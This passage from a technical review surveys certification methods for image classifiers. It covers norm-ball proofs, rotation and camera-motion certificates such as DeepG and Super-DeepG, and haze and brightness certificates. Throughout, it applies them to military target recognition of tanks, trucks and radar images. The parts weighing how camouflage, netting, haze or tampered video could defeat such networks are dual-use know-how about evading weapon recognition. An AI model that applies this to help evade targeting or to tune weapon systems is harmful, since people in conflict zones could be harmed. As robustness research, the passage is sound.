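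A network that keeps its label through such a change is too stable. Tramèr and colleagues call this excessive invariance, building on 2019 work by Jacobsen and colleagues, who defined altered images that a person would relabel but a network processes as before. To test for it, Tramèr's team wrote a program that takes a handwritten digit, finds the nearest image of a different digit after small rotations and shifts, and alters the first to resemble the second while staying within a given distance of the original. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labeled the results, and an alteration counted as a success if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. At an L∞ distance of 0.4, the program succeeded with 37% of its images and the researcher with 88%.

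They then tested a network that other researchers had certified as 87% accurate at the same distance. On the program's 100 images, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, as the proof suggested, but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the images altered by hand, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues accept that the proof is mathematically correct. The certified accuracy was misleading because it counted the original label as correct throughout the ball, even for images that people had relabeled.

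On the images that people had relabeled at a distance of 0.4, an undefended network agreed with people 51% of the time, compared with 8% to 27% for five networks hardened against small changes. Networks trained to resist larger L∞ changes agreed with people less often, and agreement had already dropped in networks trained for distances below 0.1.

Such a network can still score well on ordinary test images if the training data contain a shortcut. In the standard digit collection, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8, and small changes to an image hardly affect that number, even though it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Military data could contain a similar shortcut. If every ambulance in the training set were white and every truck green, a network could learn the color instead of the emblem and reach a high certified accuracy, but it would then fail on a green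 ambulance. Tramèr and colleagues tried to break such shortcuts by rotating and shifting the training digits. This brought the networks closer to human judgment, but those trained against large changes still did worse than the ordinary one.

How far these results apply to larger images is uncertain. Tramèr and colleagues used digits because no other image collection had networks with strong robustness over large distances. Developers still cannot certify most photographs at radii large enough to turn one large object into another, so a certificate of 1.16 for a close-up of a tank does not cover images of a different object. Tramèr and colleagues do expect the problem in any collection with small objects, because a small L2 change can hide one. Aerial images of vehicles fit that description.

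They also prove that a better distance would be hard to find. If a distance always put images with the same correct label closer together than images with different labels, a program could label any new image correctly by copying the label of its nearest known example. Finding such a distance is therefore as hard as solving the recognition problem itself.

### The dispute over norm-ball proofs

Researchers disagree about whether norm-ball robustness deserves the effort spent on it. Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that most defenses against small changes had no connection to a specific security problem. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓ_p Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, answered that the research remains worthwhile but conceded that its practical impact was unclear.

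Whether norm-ball robustness carries over to the field depends largely on what an attacker can do. In the norm-ball model, the attacker receives a fixed image and may alter every pixel, but only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make their changes undetectable and found no compelling example. Spammers write their messages from scratch, and people who stream pirated boxing matches crop the picture because their viewers don't mind. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag. A tank crew with paint and netting has similar freedom, since the tank only has to work and be hard to recognize.

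Mangal and colleagues accept that the model is unrealistic because it imposes a limit that attackers don't face and gives them complete control over the network's input, which they may not have. In a weapon, the attacker closest to this model would be an intruder who tampers with the video between the camera and the network. The intruder would have a reason to keep the changes small only if a human operator were checking the same images. On this premise, Gilmer and colleagues have the stronger argument about camouflage.

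The main reply from Mangal and colleagues is that norm-ball robustness is a minimum requirement. If noise that no person can see changes a network's answer, the network is relying on something other than the object, and there is little reason to trust it with mud or fog. This argument doesn't require a realistic attacker, but it does require a radius small enough that no change within the ball alters the correct label. It gives grounds for doubting fragile networks but doesn't show that stable ones are reliable.

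Their mathematics also includes the condition on the radius. They prove that certified accuracy is a lower limit on accuracy against any attacker who stays within the ball, provided that the correct label is constant within ε of each original image and that images with different labels are at least 2ε apart. They call this assumption mild and cite evidence that it holds for standard image collections. The emblem example violates it for any ε above 0.43. A collection can also satisfy the distance condition only because it lacks the images that would violate it. If no photograph shows the same truck with and without an emblem, the measured distances between classes will appear large enough. Defenders of norm balls could choose a smaller ε wherever small marks matter, but this would give even less protection against changes in light or position.

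Mangal and colleagues argue that researchers don't certify against all changes that preserve an image's meaning because nobody can define that set formally. A second network could judge whether two images mean the same thing, but an attacker could fool both networks at once, making the certificate worthless. This is a strong argument against seeking a general certificate, and it agrees with the proof by Tramèr and colleagues about distances, but it is weaker against certifying one well-defined change, such as a rotation of up to ten degrees. Mangal and colleagues themselves point out that researchers have done this by limiting the angle instead of the pixels, using methods first developed for norm balls.

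The loss of clean accuracy is harder to dismiss. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and waits for the network to make a mistake. A defense that lowers clean accuracy makes this attack more likely to succeed. Goodfellow, a co-author, objected to part of the argument in the same paper. He thinks the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and that developers should weigh clean accuracy against accuracy under attack by estimating how often attackers will be present.

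The networks from the 2026 verification contest allow a rough version of that estimate. Assume that an ordinary network labels 95% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly and mislabels every image that an attacker has altered within the ball. The standard network certified at 8/255 labels 57% of unaltered images and at least 35% of attacked ones correctly, so it is more accurate overall only if attackers alter more than about half of all images. For the standard network certified at 2/255, the corresponding figures are 84% and 66%, and the threshold is about 15%. Images of painted vehicles do not count toward either threshold, because the paint moves them outside the ball.

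Mangal and colleagues argue that this trade-off is not inevitable. They cite a proof that, if the classes are far enough apart, there is a function that is accurate, robust and easy to certify through a Lipschitz bound. They add that the proof doesn't show how to train such a network, which would need more capacity than an ordinary one. The contest results from three years later suggest that the gap is still wide in practice.

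Both sides agree that defenses without proofs are weak. Gilmer and colleagues mention 18 proposed defenses that later attacks showed to be less robust than their designers had reported. Mangal and colleagues argue that a certificate ends this cycle of defense and attack, because no future attack within the ball can succeed on a certified image. An attacker can still go outside the ball or try to make the certification fail, which Mangal and colleagues note can make a system less useful. For a crew that wants to hide a tank, a system that declines to classify the image may be as good as one that misclassifies it.

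### Evidence on whether robustness carries over

A certificate could still be useful outside its ball if networks that resist small changes also tended to resist larger ones. Mangal and colleagues claim such benefits, citing studies, mostly from 2018 to 2022, that link norm-ball robustness to better handling of out-of-distribution images and easier adaptation to new tasks. They also cite work in which networks trained for robustness were more often correct on images where their answer was stable. If that held for field images, an operator could treat a stable answer as evidence, though not proof, that the label is right.

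According to Wang and colleagues, the German specification DIN SPEC 92001-2 distinguishes robustness to deliberate attacks from robustness to corrupted data, and places shifts and rotations in the second group. Researchers use proofs mainly for deliberate attacks, and usually assess robustness to corruption such as blur, rain and snow on collections of test images. Robey (2024) makes a similar division in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* and develops separate training methods for bounded changes and natural variation.

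By definition, a certificate at 8/255 carries over to any brightening of up to 0.031, because the brighter image is inside the ball. Results outside the ball are mixed, even for similar kinds of change. *Adversarial examples and where to find them* reports that training against L∞ changes was surprisingly effective at improving robustness in other norms. But robustness may not extend to a larger radius in the same norm. Tramèr and colleagues note that a digit classifier trained to resist L∞ changes of 0.3 has very little resistance to changes of 0.4.

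Small movements defeat many hardened networks. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) points out that networks trained against L∞ changes remain vulnerable to small rotations and shifts, and Sharif and colleagues report the same of the leading norm-based defenses of their time. More recently, Durand and colleagues tested networks from the yearly verification contest against changes in camera position. They found systematic weaknesses in some of the networks, and practical vulnerabilities to camera motion in one that recognizes runways. Networks used to study norm-ball proofs can therefore fail when the camera moves, but because not all the contest networks were trained for robustness, the tests don't show whether norm-ball training made them more or less vulnerable.

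Gilmer and colleagues ran a more direct test on what was then the best defense for handwritten digits, a network trained to resist L∞ changes of up to 0.3. They altered only the background, defined as all pixels more than two steps from a bright one. A person could still read every digit, but the network's accuracy under this attack was 0%. In a second test, they drew a single line across the image at a random position and angle. This attack needed no knowledge of the network and found an error within six tries half of the time. The altered images were far outside the ball, so neither result contradicts the network's claimed robustness. Both tests are closer than the original one to a vehicle under a net or behind a branch.

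Training for norm-ball robustness can also do harm. Tramèr and colleagues found that the excessive invariance described above extends beyond the training radius, although the robustness does not. Digit classifiers trained at a distance of 0.2 were worse than an ordinary network at detecting meaningful changes of 0.3 or more. Tramèr and colleagues also cite three 2019 studies that found hardening a network against one kind of small change can reduce its robustness to another.

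Haze could expose this weakness because it lowers the contrast between an object and its surroundings, and a network trained to ignore faint differences may then ignore the object. This is a prediction from the distance calculations, since none of the tests described here evaluated certified networks against real haze, printed patches or camouflaged vehicles.

To find out whether certification training helps in the field, a developer can train two networks of the same design on the same target images, one with the certification method and one without, and test both on images with haze, new viewpoints and partial cover. The developer should compare the networks' accuracy under each condition, not their drop from clean accuracy. If haze lowered the certified network's accuracy from 57% to 50% and the ordinary network's from 95% to 70%, the certified network would have the smaller drop but would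 still mislabel half of the images.

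## Certificates for rotation, scale and viewpoint

A geometric certificate covers rotations, shifts and changes of size within set limits, however much they change the pixel values. It can therefore include movements that take an image far outside any useful norm ball. Researchers have computed such certificates for rotations since 2019 and, more recently, for camera movements. Their value for a military vehicle depends on whether a program can calculate the new view from the old one.

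### A rotation range is a curve

To rotate a picture, a program works backward. For each pixel of the new picture, it calculates which point of the original would land there and takes the brightness at that point. Consider a pixel 60 places to the right of the center and a rotation of 10 degrees. The matching point in the original lies 59.09 places to the right of the center and 10.42 places above or below it, depending on the direction of the turn. No pixel sits exactly there, so the program mixes the four nearest ones, here with weights of 0.53, 0.38, 0.05 and 0.04. This mixing is called bilinear interpolation. The new value of the pixel at position (i, j) is

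p(θ) = I(R⁻¹(i, j)),

where R⁻¹ turns the position back by the angle θ and I mixes the neighbors.

A rotation varies only the angle. As the angle goes from −10 to 10 degrees, all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 color photograph change together, and the picture traces a curve through the space of possible images. In a norm ball, by contrast, the pixels can change independently. The curve is also hard to enclose without including images that no rotation produces. For example, averaging the photograph turned 10 degrees left with the same photograph turned 10 degrees right gives a double exposure. Any convex region, such as a box, that contains both turned photographs also contains this average, so a proof over that region has to cover it too.

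Pixels far from the center are the hardest to handle. Over this range, a pixel 60 pixels from the center takes its value from points along an arc about 21 pixels long, and that value changes at every edge the arc crosses. The arc for a pixel three pixels from the center is only about one pixel long. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) describes geometric robustness as intrinsically much harder to verify than norm-ball robustness because the pixel values vary so nonlinearly.

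### How DeepG encloses the curve

The tool Semantify-NN treats the rotation as extra layers in front of the network and bounds each operation in turn, including the sine, the cosine and the mixing of neighboring pixels. Bounding each operation separately often makes the final bounds loose, according to *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026). DeepG, introduced in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019), instead treats all the operations from the angle to the pixel value as a single function.

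DeepG begins by sampling angles. In the paper's example, a handwritten digit turns from 0 to 45 degrees. At angles of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, one of its pixels has the values 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The program then finds the straight line that stays below these samples with the smallest average gap, and a similar line above them. The lower line, 1.07 − 0.90θ, touches the first and last samples.

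This line is a valid lower limit at the five samples but not everywhere between 0 and 45 degrees. At an angle of zero it gives 1.07, which is brighter than white. DeepG corrects it with a Lipschitz constant L, which here limits how fast the gap between the pixel value and the line can change with the angle. If the gap is g at the middle of an interval of width w, it is at least g − L·w/2 everywhere in the interval. The program divides the range into intervals and keeps splitting the one with the worst guarantee until it has found the largest error to within a chosen tolerance. In the example, the line is too high by 0.08 to 0.10 at its worst point. Lowering it by 0.10 gives 0.97 − 0.90θ, which holds at every angle in the range.

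A straight line fits a short piece of a curve better than a long one, so DeepG splits the range of angles and repeats these steps for each piece. It then passes the two lines for every pixel to a network verifier, which uses bound propagation to try to prove that the label stays the same. The lines form a narrow tube around the curve, and because they all depend on the same angle, the verifier can account for the pixels changing together. DeepG certifies the image only if the proof succeeds for every piece.

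For rotations of up to 10 degrees either way on CIFAR-10, Balunović and colleagues' method, DeepG, certified 87.8% of the images that the network labeled correctly. With a separate range for each pixel, the verifier certified 28.4%. Counting mislabeled images in the total lowers DeepG's share to about 62.5%. For digits shifted by up to two pixels horizontally and vertically, DeepG certified 77% of the correctly labeled images, and separate ranges certified none.

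They also compared training methods on these shifted digits, which bears on whether norm-ball robustness carries over to other changes.

| Training | Images with a damaging shift found | Certified by DeepG |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52% | 12% |
| Against L∞ changes | 45.5% | 20.2% |
| With shifted images | 4% | 46.5% |
| Both | 1% | 77% |

Training against L∞ changes alone gave little protection against shifts, but combining it with training on shifted images made the network much easier to certify than training on shifted images alone. This is probably because the tube around the curve also contains small, noise-like pixel changes, which the proof has to cover.

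### Super-DeepG

DeepG is slow because it solves a separate optimization problem for each pixel and then splits intervals one at a time. In April 2026, Cohen and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA presented Super-DeepG, which replaces both steps with calculations that a graphics processor can run for all pixels at once. They want to verify networks that find the runway during a landing.

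The first change works because the best lower line always touches at least one sample. If it touched none, raising it slightly would reduce the average gap while keeping it below every sample. Super-DeepG therefore tries each sample as the point of contact and uses a formula to find the best slope. The second change is to cut the range into equal intervals at the start, using enough of them to guarantee the tolerance that DeepG reaches by repeated splitting. The number of intervals must be at least L times the width of the range, divided by twice the tolerance.

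| Images and change | Clean accuracy | Certified by DeepG | Certified by Super-DeepG | Seconds per image, DeepG | Seconds per image, Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to ±30° | 98% | 98% | 98% | 210.72 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to ±10° | 74% | 65% | 65% | 2,389.70 | 7.58 |
| MNIST, shift up to ±1 pixel each way | 99% | 98% | 98% | 460.93 | 1.34 |

Super-DeepG was more than 500 times faster than DeepG on the rotated digits, partly because it ran on a graphics processor and DeepG ran on an ordinary one. Each percentage is based on the first 100 test images, so the 65% figure could be several points off for the whole collection. Even so, a proof that took 40 minutes per photograph now takes less than eight seconds, and sampling fewer angles cut this to 1.90 seconds without changing the result.

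The size of the pieces matters more than the precision of the lines. Both programs certified 86% of the digits with six-degree pieces and 98% with one-degree pieces, which was every digit the network labeled correctly. The 2024 piecewise linear approximation method, which uses several lines for each limit, certified 91% with six-degree pieces but took 28.3 seconds per image.

Larger images remain difficult to certify. Cohen and colleagues report that DeepG does not scale to TinyImageNet at all. On a network that had not been trained to handle rotation, Super-DeepG certified 18% of TinyImageNet images for rotations of up to 5 degrees either way, taking 3.73 seconds per image. A second network, trained for geometric certification, labeled 26% of the unrotated images correctly, and Super-DeepG certified 13%.

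### Smoothing over movements

Randomized smoothing can also use random movements instead of pixel noise. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) shifts an image many times at random and takes the classifier's most common label. A shift of three pixels followed by one of four in the same direction is the same as a shift of seven, provided the program fills the border suitably. An attacker's shift therefore only moves the center of the distribution of random shifts, and the overlap argument for ordinary smoothing gives a radius measured in pixels of movement. On ImageNet, TSS certified 50% of images for shifts of up to 100 pixels.

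Turning a picture twice by 15 degrees gives a slightly different result from turning it once by 30, because the program mixes neighboring pixels at each turn. TSS therefore uses norm balls for rotations. It rotates the image to several hundred angles (556 in one CIFAR-10 setup), adds pixel noise to each rotated copy and uses ordinary smoothing to compute an L2 radius within which the vote cannot change. It also computes an upper limit on the distance between any rotated image in the range and the nearest sampled one. If this limit is smaller than every radius, the balls cover every rotated image in the range.

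With this method, Li and colleagues certified 70.6% of CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 10 degrees either way and 63.6% for up to 30 degrees. They reported 62.5% and 10.6% for DeepG. On ImageNet, which was too large for DeepG, they certified 30.4% of images for rotations of up to 30 degrees.

Apart from rounding errors, DeepG and Super-DeepG prove that the network itself gives the same label at every angle in the range. TSS, like ordinary smoothing, gives a guarantee with 99.9% confidence, and only for the smoothed classifier that takes the vote. TSS also blacks out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the picture, because pixels near the corners would otherwise change abruptly. This removes 21% of a square frame, so a truck in a corner would disappear. Cohen and colleagues ruled out smoothing because they need a guarantee that does not depend on chance.

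A guarantee can also come with lower measured accuracy. When Li and colleagues changed the size of ImageNet photographs by up to 30%, their smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 26.4% and was right on 36.4% of images under the strongest attacks they tried. An ordinary network was right on 49.8% under the same kinds of attack, though it has no certificate, so a stronger attack might lower that figure. But an attacker who can vary only one number, such as size or angle, has limited options, and a developer can test thousands of values directly. A certificate for a single parameter therefore adds less to careful testing than a norm-ball certificate does.

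### Moving the camera

When a camera moves, nearby objects shift more in the picture than distant ones. Durand and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the scene is flat, like a runway or a traffic sign. Two photographs of a flat surface are related by a homography, a 3 by 3 matrix that converts positions in one photograph into positions in the other:

H = K(R − t·nᵀ/d)K⁻¹.

Here K describes the lens, R is the camera's rotation, t is its change of position, n is the direction the surface faces and d is the distance to it. The method maps each pixel through the inverse of H, interpolates between neighboring pixels and bounds the result with linear functions and a Lipschitz constant, much as DeepG does.

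If the camera turns without changing position, t is zero and the formula no longer depends on the surface. The calculation then holds for any scene, so a certificate of this kind could cover a drone camera that wobbles on its mount. If the camera changes position, the calculation is exact only for a flat scene in which nothing hides anything else.

Durand and colleagues tested networks from the yearly verification contest on 100 images from each dataset. The table shows the share of cases in which they proved the network robust to the camera turning by up to five degrees in one direction.

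| Camera turn | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (tilting sideways) | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch (up or down) | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw (left or right) | 25% | 7% | 0% |

Roll rotates the picture in its plane, and developers often include such rotations in training. A good result for in-plane rotation is therefore weak evidence of robustness to pitch or yaw. The method also certified fewer images over wider ranges. For yaw on MNIST, the share fell from 76% at one degree to 25% at five and zero at ten, although splitting the range into pieces might raise these figures. On a runway-visibility classifier for pilots, the method certified 16% of images for camera movements of 10 centimeters and 1% for turns of one degree.

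Part of the difficulty comes from the edges of the picture. When a program turns an image, some pixels in the new frame fall outside the original, and the program must fill them, usually with black. On CIFAR-10, filling them with a mirror image instead raised the certified share for a yaw of 2.5 degrees from 34% to 42%. A real camera would record more of the road or field there, so near the edges the certificate covers pictures that no camera would take. A developer could avoid this by transforming a larger photograph and then cropping it.

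For scenes that are not flat, the program needs the distance to each surface. Durand and colleagues cite work by Hu and others that applies smoothing to camera motion but requires a point cloud, a list of measured positions in three dimensions. A program can use these positions to calculate where each point would appear from another camera position. A developer could scan vehicles on a test range, but an operator is unlikely to have a scan of an enemy truck in its current surroundings before the drone first sees it.

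Another option is to train a second network to generate the missing views. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, warn that a proof based on such a network may not cover all the images a real camera would record.

### A truck seen from a drone

If a drone hovering directly above a truck turns in place, the truck, its shadow and the road all rotate together in the picture. In-plane rotation describes this change exactly, except at the edges of the frame. If the truck turns instead, the road stays where it is and the shadow still points away from the sun, so rotating the whole photograph no longer gives an accurate picture of the new view.

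Changing the camera's height roughly rescales the image. For a photograph taken from 100 meters, a certificate for sizes up to 30% smaller or larger would correspond to heights from about 143 down to 77 meters. But enlarging a photograph doesn't add the detail that a camera would record from closer up, such as lettering on the roof.

The flat-scene assumption is nearly correct for small sideways movements. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, moving the drone one meter sideways shifts the road by 20 pixels in the picture and the truck's roof by 20.6. Moving it ten meters shifts them by 200 and 206 pixels, so a homography fitted to the road would misplace the roof by six pixels, on a truck about 160 pixels long.

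Larger movements bring new surfaces into view. If the drone moves until it sees the truck from 30 degrees off the vertical, the roof's apparent area is 20 × cos 30°, or 17.3 square meters, and the long side's is 24 × sin 30°, or 12 square meters. The long side, which the first photograph didn't show, now makes up about 41% of the visible truck. Walking around the truck at ground level, from the back to the side, would replace nearly everything in view.

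Tighter bounds cannot make up for surfaces missing from the original photograph. Two trucks could have identical roofs, with a red cross on the side of only one. Both would look the same from directly above, so the program could not determine from that photograph which side view to include. Certifying the side view requires other information, such as a scan of the vehicle or photographs from other angles.

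A developer could photograph each vehicle from many directions and certify a small range of camera turns at each position. In one-degree steps, covering a full circle and every downward angle from 0 to 90 degrees would take 32,760 photographs per vehicle. The certificates would not cover the positions in between, so the developer would still have to rely on ordinary tests there.

### Radar images

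The difference between rotating an image and changing the viewpoint is even larger for radar. A vehicle blocks the beam and leaves a dark shadow on the ground behind it. Rotating the image by 30 degrees turns the shadow too, but if the vehicle itself turns by 30 degrees, its shadow still points away from the radar. Turning the vehicle also changes the angles at which its metal faces meet the beam, so different parts appear bright.

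Changing the radar's downward angle also changes the length of a vehicle's shadow without changing the vehicle's size, an effect that resizing an image can't reproduce. On level ground, a 3-meter-high vehicle casts a shadow about 9.8 meters long at 17 degrees below the horizontal, the angle for MSTAR's training images. The shadow is 11.2 meters long at 15 degrees, the standard test angle, but only 3 meters long at 45 degrees, one of the angles in the extended tests.

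Measured accuracy also falls when the angle changes. In Shaya's experiments on civilian vehicles, described earlier, accuracy fell by more than half as the gap to the nearest training angle grew from 15 to 45 degrees. The random pixel noise that Fein-Ashley and colleagues added to MSTAR images lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by only about two percentage points. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different vehicles and networks, but it suggests that developers should pay more attention to changes of angle than to slight noise. None of the geometric certificates described here has been tested on radar images.

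### Turrets and other moving parts

Rotating a whole picture can't represent a tank whose turret turns while its hull stays still. A method by Estornell and colleagues could handle part of this problem. It splits a picture into objects, gives each its own movement, and uses DeepG's approach to compute limits on each object's pixel values. It then layers the objects over the background to get limits for the full picture. One of their examples is a simulated two-link arm in which the position of the second link depends on the angle of the first.

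The method is meant to predict the behavior of a controller that steers from images, and it was tested on simple simulated scenes. A developer could apply the same idea to a tank seen from directly above, with the turret as a separate layer that turns over the hull. From the side, a turning turret exposes surfaces that the original image lacks. Differences in equipment, such as added fuel barrels or reactive armor, are not movements, so they would need their own images or models.

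### Combined changes, wider ranges and detectors

In the field, several of these changes happen at once. Balunović and colleagues certified 87.8% of correctly classified digits for rotations of up to 30 degrees either way. When they combined rotations of only 5 degrees with 5% changes in size and small changes in contrast and brightness, the share fell to 34%. However, they trained a separate network for each test.

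Combining parameters also multiplies the number of pieces. A camera can move in three directions and rotate about three axes, and splitting each of these six ranges into 20 pieces gives 64 million combinations. At Super-DeepG's fastest rate on CIFAR-10, about a tenth of a second per piece, checking them all for one image would take 70 days, and each piece would probably take longer with six parameters.

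A certificate also covers only the range it was proved for. A proof for rotations of up to 10 degrees doesn't cover 11 degrees, but a truck seen from above can point in any direction. Checking a full circle in one-degree pieces would take only about half a minute per image at the same rate. Training a network that keeps the correct label at every heading is harder.

None of the geometric certificates above is for a detector. The method of Estornell and colleagues certifies a controller and the others certify classifiers, though Cohen and colleagues name detection as their next step. A detector's correct output changes when the picture rotates. Suppose a truck fills an upright box of 160 by 50 pixels. After a rotation of 10 degrees, the smallest upright box around the same rectangle is 166 by 77 pixels, and the old and new boxes share only 62% of the area they cover together. A proof that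 the detector's output never changes would therefore guarantee a badly placed box. The developer has to state how the box should change with the angle and prove that the detector's output changes that way.

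## Certificates for light, haze and weather

Light and weather change a picture without moving anything in it. A semantic certificate covers a range of these changes, such as every brightness level up to a stated limit. A formula gives the new pixel values from the old ones for changes in brightness, contrast, blur and haze. Snow, rain, mud, shadows and the seasons have no such formula because the new picture depends on things the original doesn't show, such as where the snow settles. To certify against these, developers train a second neural network to generate the changed pictures, so the certificate covers real conditions only to the extent that the generated pictures match them.

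### Brightness, contrast and blur

Multiplying the contrast by c and adding b to the brightness turns a pixel value x into

x′ = c·x + b,

with results below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. In a given photograph x is a known number, so x′ depends linearly on c and b. A verifier can therefore take c and b as its inputs and compute the pixels from them. Two ReLUs reproduce the cut-offs exactly, since ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1) equals v between 0 and 1 and stays at the limits outside that range. The verifier now has two inputs instead of the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 color photograph. A brightening of 0.1, which lies far outside any usual norm ball, is a short range of one input.

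Blur is less simple. Each blurred pixel is a weighted average of its neighbors, with weights that follow a bell curve whose width sets the strength of the blur. The weights don't change in proportion to the width, so the blurred pictures form a curved path that the verifier has to enclose, as with rotation.

### Uniform haze

Haze blocks part of the light from the scene and adds light that the air scatters toward the camera. A common formula is

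I′ = t·I + (1 − t)·A,

where I is the pixel value in clear air, A is the brightness of the haze and t is the share of the scene's light that reaches the camera. With t = 0.8 and A = 0.9, a pixel of 0.30 becomes 0.24 + 0.18 = 0.42. A pixel of 0.50 becomes 0.58, so the difference between the two falls from 0.20 to 0.16. Uniform haze shrinks every difference in the picture by the factor t.

If t is the same for all pixels, the pictures between t = 1 and t = 0.8 form a straight line segment from the clear photograph to the hazy one. The verifier needs only t as its input. Because the segment is straight, the verifier also avoids the main difficulty with rotation, which is having to enclose a curve in a wider tube.

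The two-input network from the bound-propagation example shows how much this helps. Its inputs are 0.6 and 0.4 in clear air, and haze with A = 0.9 changes them to 0.9 − 0.3t and 0.9 − 0.5t. Substituting these into the network gives

margin = 0.9 − 0.4t.

The margin is 0.5 in clear air, 0.58 at t = 0.8 and 0.66 in the thicker haze at t = 0.6, so the label is proved stable over the whole segment. At t = 0.6 the second input has moved by 0.20. No norm-ball proof could have covered haze this thick, because the L∞ ball would need a radius of at least 0.20 and the network is already fragile at 0.16.

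The result depends on the color of the haze. For dark smoke with A = 0.1, the margin is 1.2t − 0.7 down to t = 0.375, and the label changes once t drops below about 0.58, so a certificate for pale haze doesn't cover smoke. A developer can include a range of haze colors by treating b = (1 − t)·A as a second input, since t·I + b is still linear.

A proof can also succeed merely because the network gives a blank picture the same label as the object, which can then keep that label through any amount of haze. In the pale haze, the margin keeps rising until t = 0, when both inputs are 0.9 and the picture is blank. The formula also preserves contrast that a camera would lose. At t = 0.02, a contrast of 0.2 shrinks to about one step of an 8-bit image, and sensor noise hides the object before the haze gets that thick. A verifier that computes with exact numbers can still distinguish the object from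 its background.

The formula also works in reverse, which is useful for an image that arrives from the field. If an operator can estimate t and A, the verifier can start from the hazy image and check whether the label would stay the same as the haze thinned to nothing. This again requires only one input. However, removing the haze divides all differences by t, so at t = 0.25 it quadruples the sensor noise.

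### Haze that depends on distance

In real haze, t falls with the distance d to each surface, roughly as t = exp(−β·d), where β is the density of the haze. If 80% of the light gets through over one kilometer, 51% gets through over three. Suppose a vehicle one kilometer away stands in front of a ridge three kilometers away, and both have a pixel value of 0.30 in clear air. With A = 0.9, the vehicle becomes 0.42 and the ridge 0.59, so a dark outline appears where there was none, whereas uniform haze can only weaken outlines.

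If the developer knows the distance to the surface in each pixel, β is still the only input, but the pictures form a curve. The verifier can enclose this curve with pairs of straight lines, much as DeepG does for rotation. If the distances are unknown, the verifier has to let t vary separately for every pixel. A pixel of 0.30 could take any value from 0.30 to 0.42, regardless of its neighbors' values. That range is about 31 steps, compared with 8 in the usual L∞ ball, and the set includes speckled patterns that no haze would produce.

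The uniform formula's error depends on the direction of view. For a drone 100 meters directly above a truck, if t is 0.8 at the ground, it is 0.805 at a roof three meters up, so the formula is nearly exact. The formula can be badly wrong for a camera pointed toward the horizon, which sees surfaces at very different distances.

### Added input layers

*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) introduced Semantify-NN, described earlier for rotation. Its extra layers turn a few parameters into pixel values, and an existing norm-ball verifier then verifies the combined network. The simplest cases are color changes. The red, green and blue values are each piecewise linear functions of hue, so a few ReLUs can reproduce them exactly.

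They compared this with giving each pixel its own range. The table shows the average change they could certify and the average change at which a search found an error. Hue runs from 0 to 6 around the color wheel, and the other two scales run from 0 to 1.

| Change and images | Separate pixel ranges | Added layers | Added layers, range split into pieces | Error found at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue, CIFAR-10 | 0.046 | 0.395 | 1.794 | 1.964 |
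| Lightness, CIFAR-10 | 0.002 | 0.080 | 0.273 | 0.303 |
| Lightness, traffic signs | 0.005 | 0.134 | 0.332 | 0.365 |
| Saturation, traffic signs | 0.020 | 0.380 | 0.435 | 0.444 |

With splitting, the proofs covered at least 90% of the distance to a known error, so tighter bounds could add little. But the networks were small, and the test used only one randomly chosen wrong label per image. A certificate against all wrong labels could cover less.

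*Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, 2022) later made the splitting more efficient with VeeP, which uses the outcome and running time of earlier pieces to predict how large the next piece should be. With a limit of 90 minutes, VeeP certified on average 96% of the largest certifiable range in 29 minutes, while splitting the range into equal pieces reached 73% in 62 minutes. The tests included brightness, contrast and color changes on networks as large as AlexNet, an early network for ImageNet photographs. The 96% describes how close the proof comes to the point where the network fails, so a network that failed after a slight brightening could have the same score.

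### Haze limits in DeepCert

In *DeepCert*, Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021) measured how much haze, contrast change or blur a network can withstand. Their haze level is 1 − t, so 0 is clear air and 1 is a blank image in the color of the haze. For each image, the program starts at a level of 0.5 and keeps halving the interval until it finds, to within 0.002, the level at which the label changes. At each step it can either test the image at that level alone or use the verifier Marabou to try to prove that the label stays the same at every level up to that one.

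The tests used networks that read speed-limit signs in 32-by-32-pixel images. The table gives the smallest L∞ change and the smallest haze level that altered the label for four of the reported images.

| Image | L∞, network 1A | L∞, network 1B | Haze, network 1A | Haze, network 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.623 | 0.525 |
| 114 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.451 | 0.225 |
| 47 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.592 | 0.752 |
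| 52 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.830 | 0.654 |

By the L∞ measure, network 1B is at least as robust as 1A on all four images, but 1A withstands more haze on three of them. An L∞ change of 0.002 is half a brightness level in an 8-bit image, yet the same network's label for image 4 did not change until haze had replaced 62% of the light from the sign. This counts against the argument that norm-ball robustness is a minimum requirement for handling fog. The evidence covers only a few images and perfectly uniform haze, and these two networks were the least accurate of the six in the study.

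Paterson and colleagues checked 30 images with both a proof and tests, and the two methods gave the same haze limit for each image. They point out that this need not hold for every image. The agreement still supports the view that a proof adds little to careful testing when only one number varies.

The network with the highest accuracy in clear air, 98.8%, fell behind another at haze levels above about 0.7. Haze had almost no effect on the recognition of one class of sign because two of the networks gave that label to the blank picture. A developer of a target-recognition network should check what label it gives a blank picture before trusting a wide haze certificate.

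### Blends of two pictures

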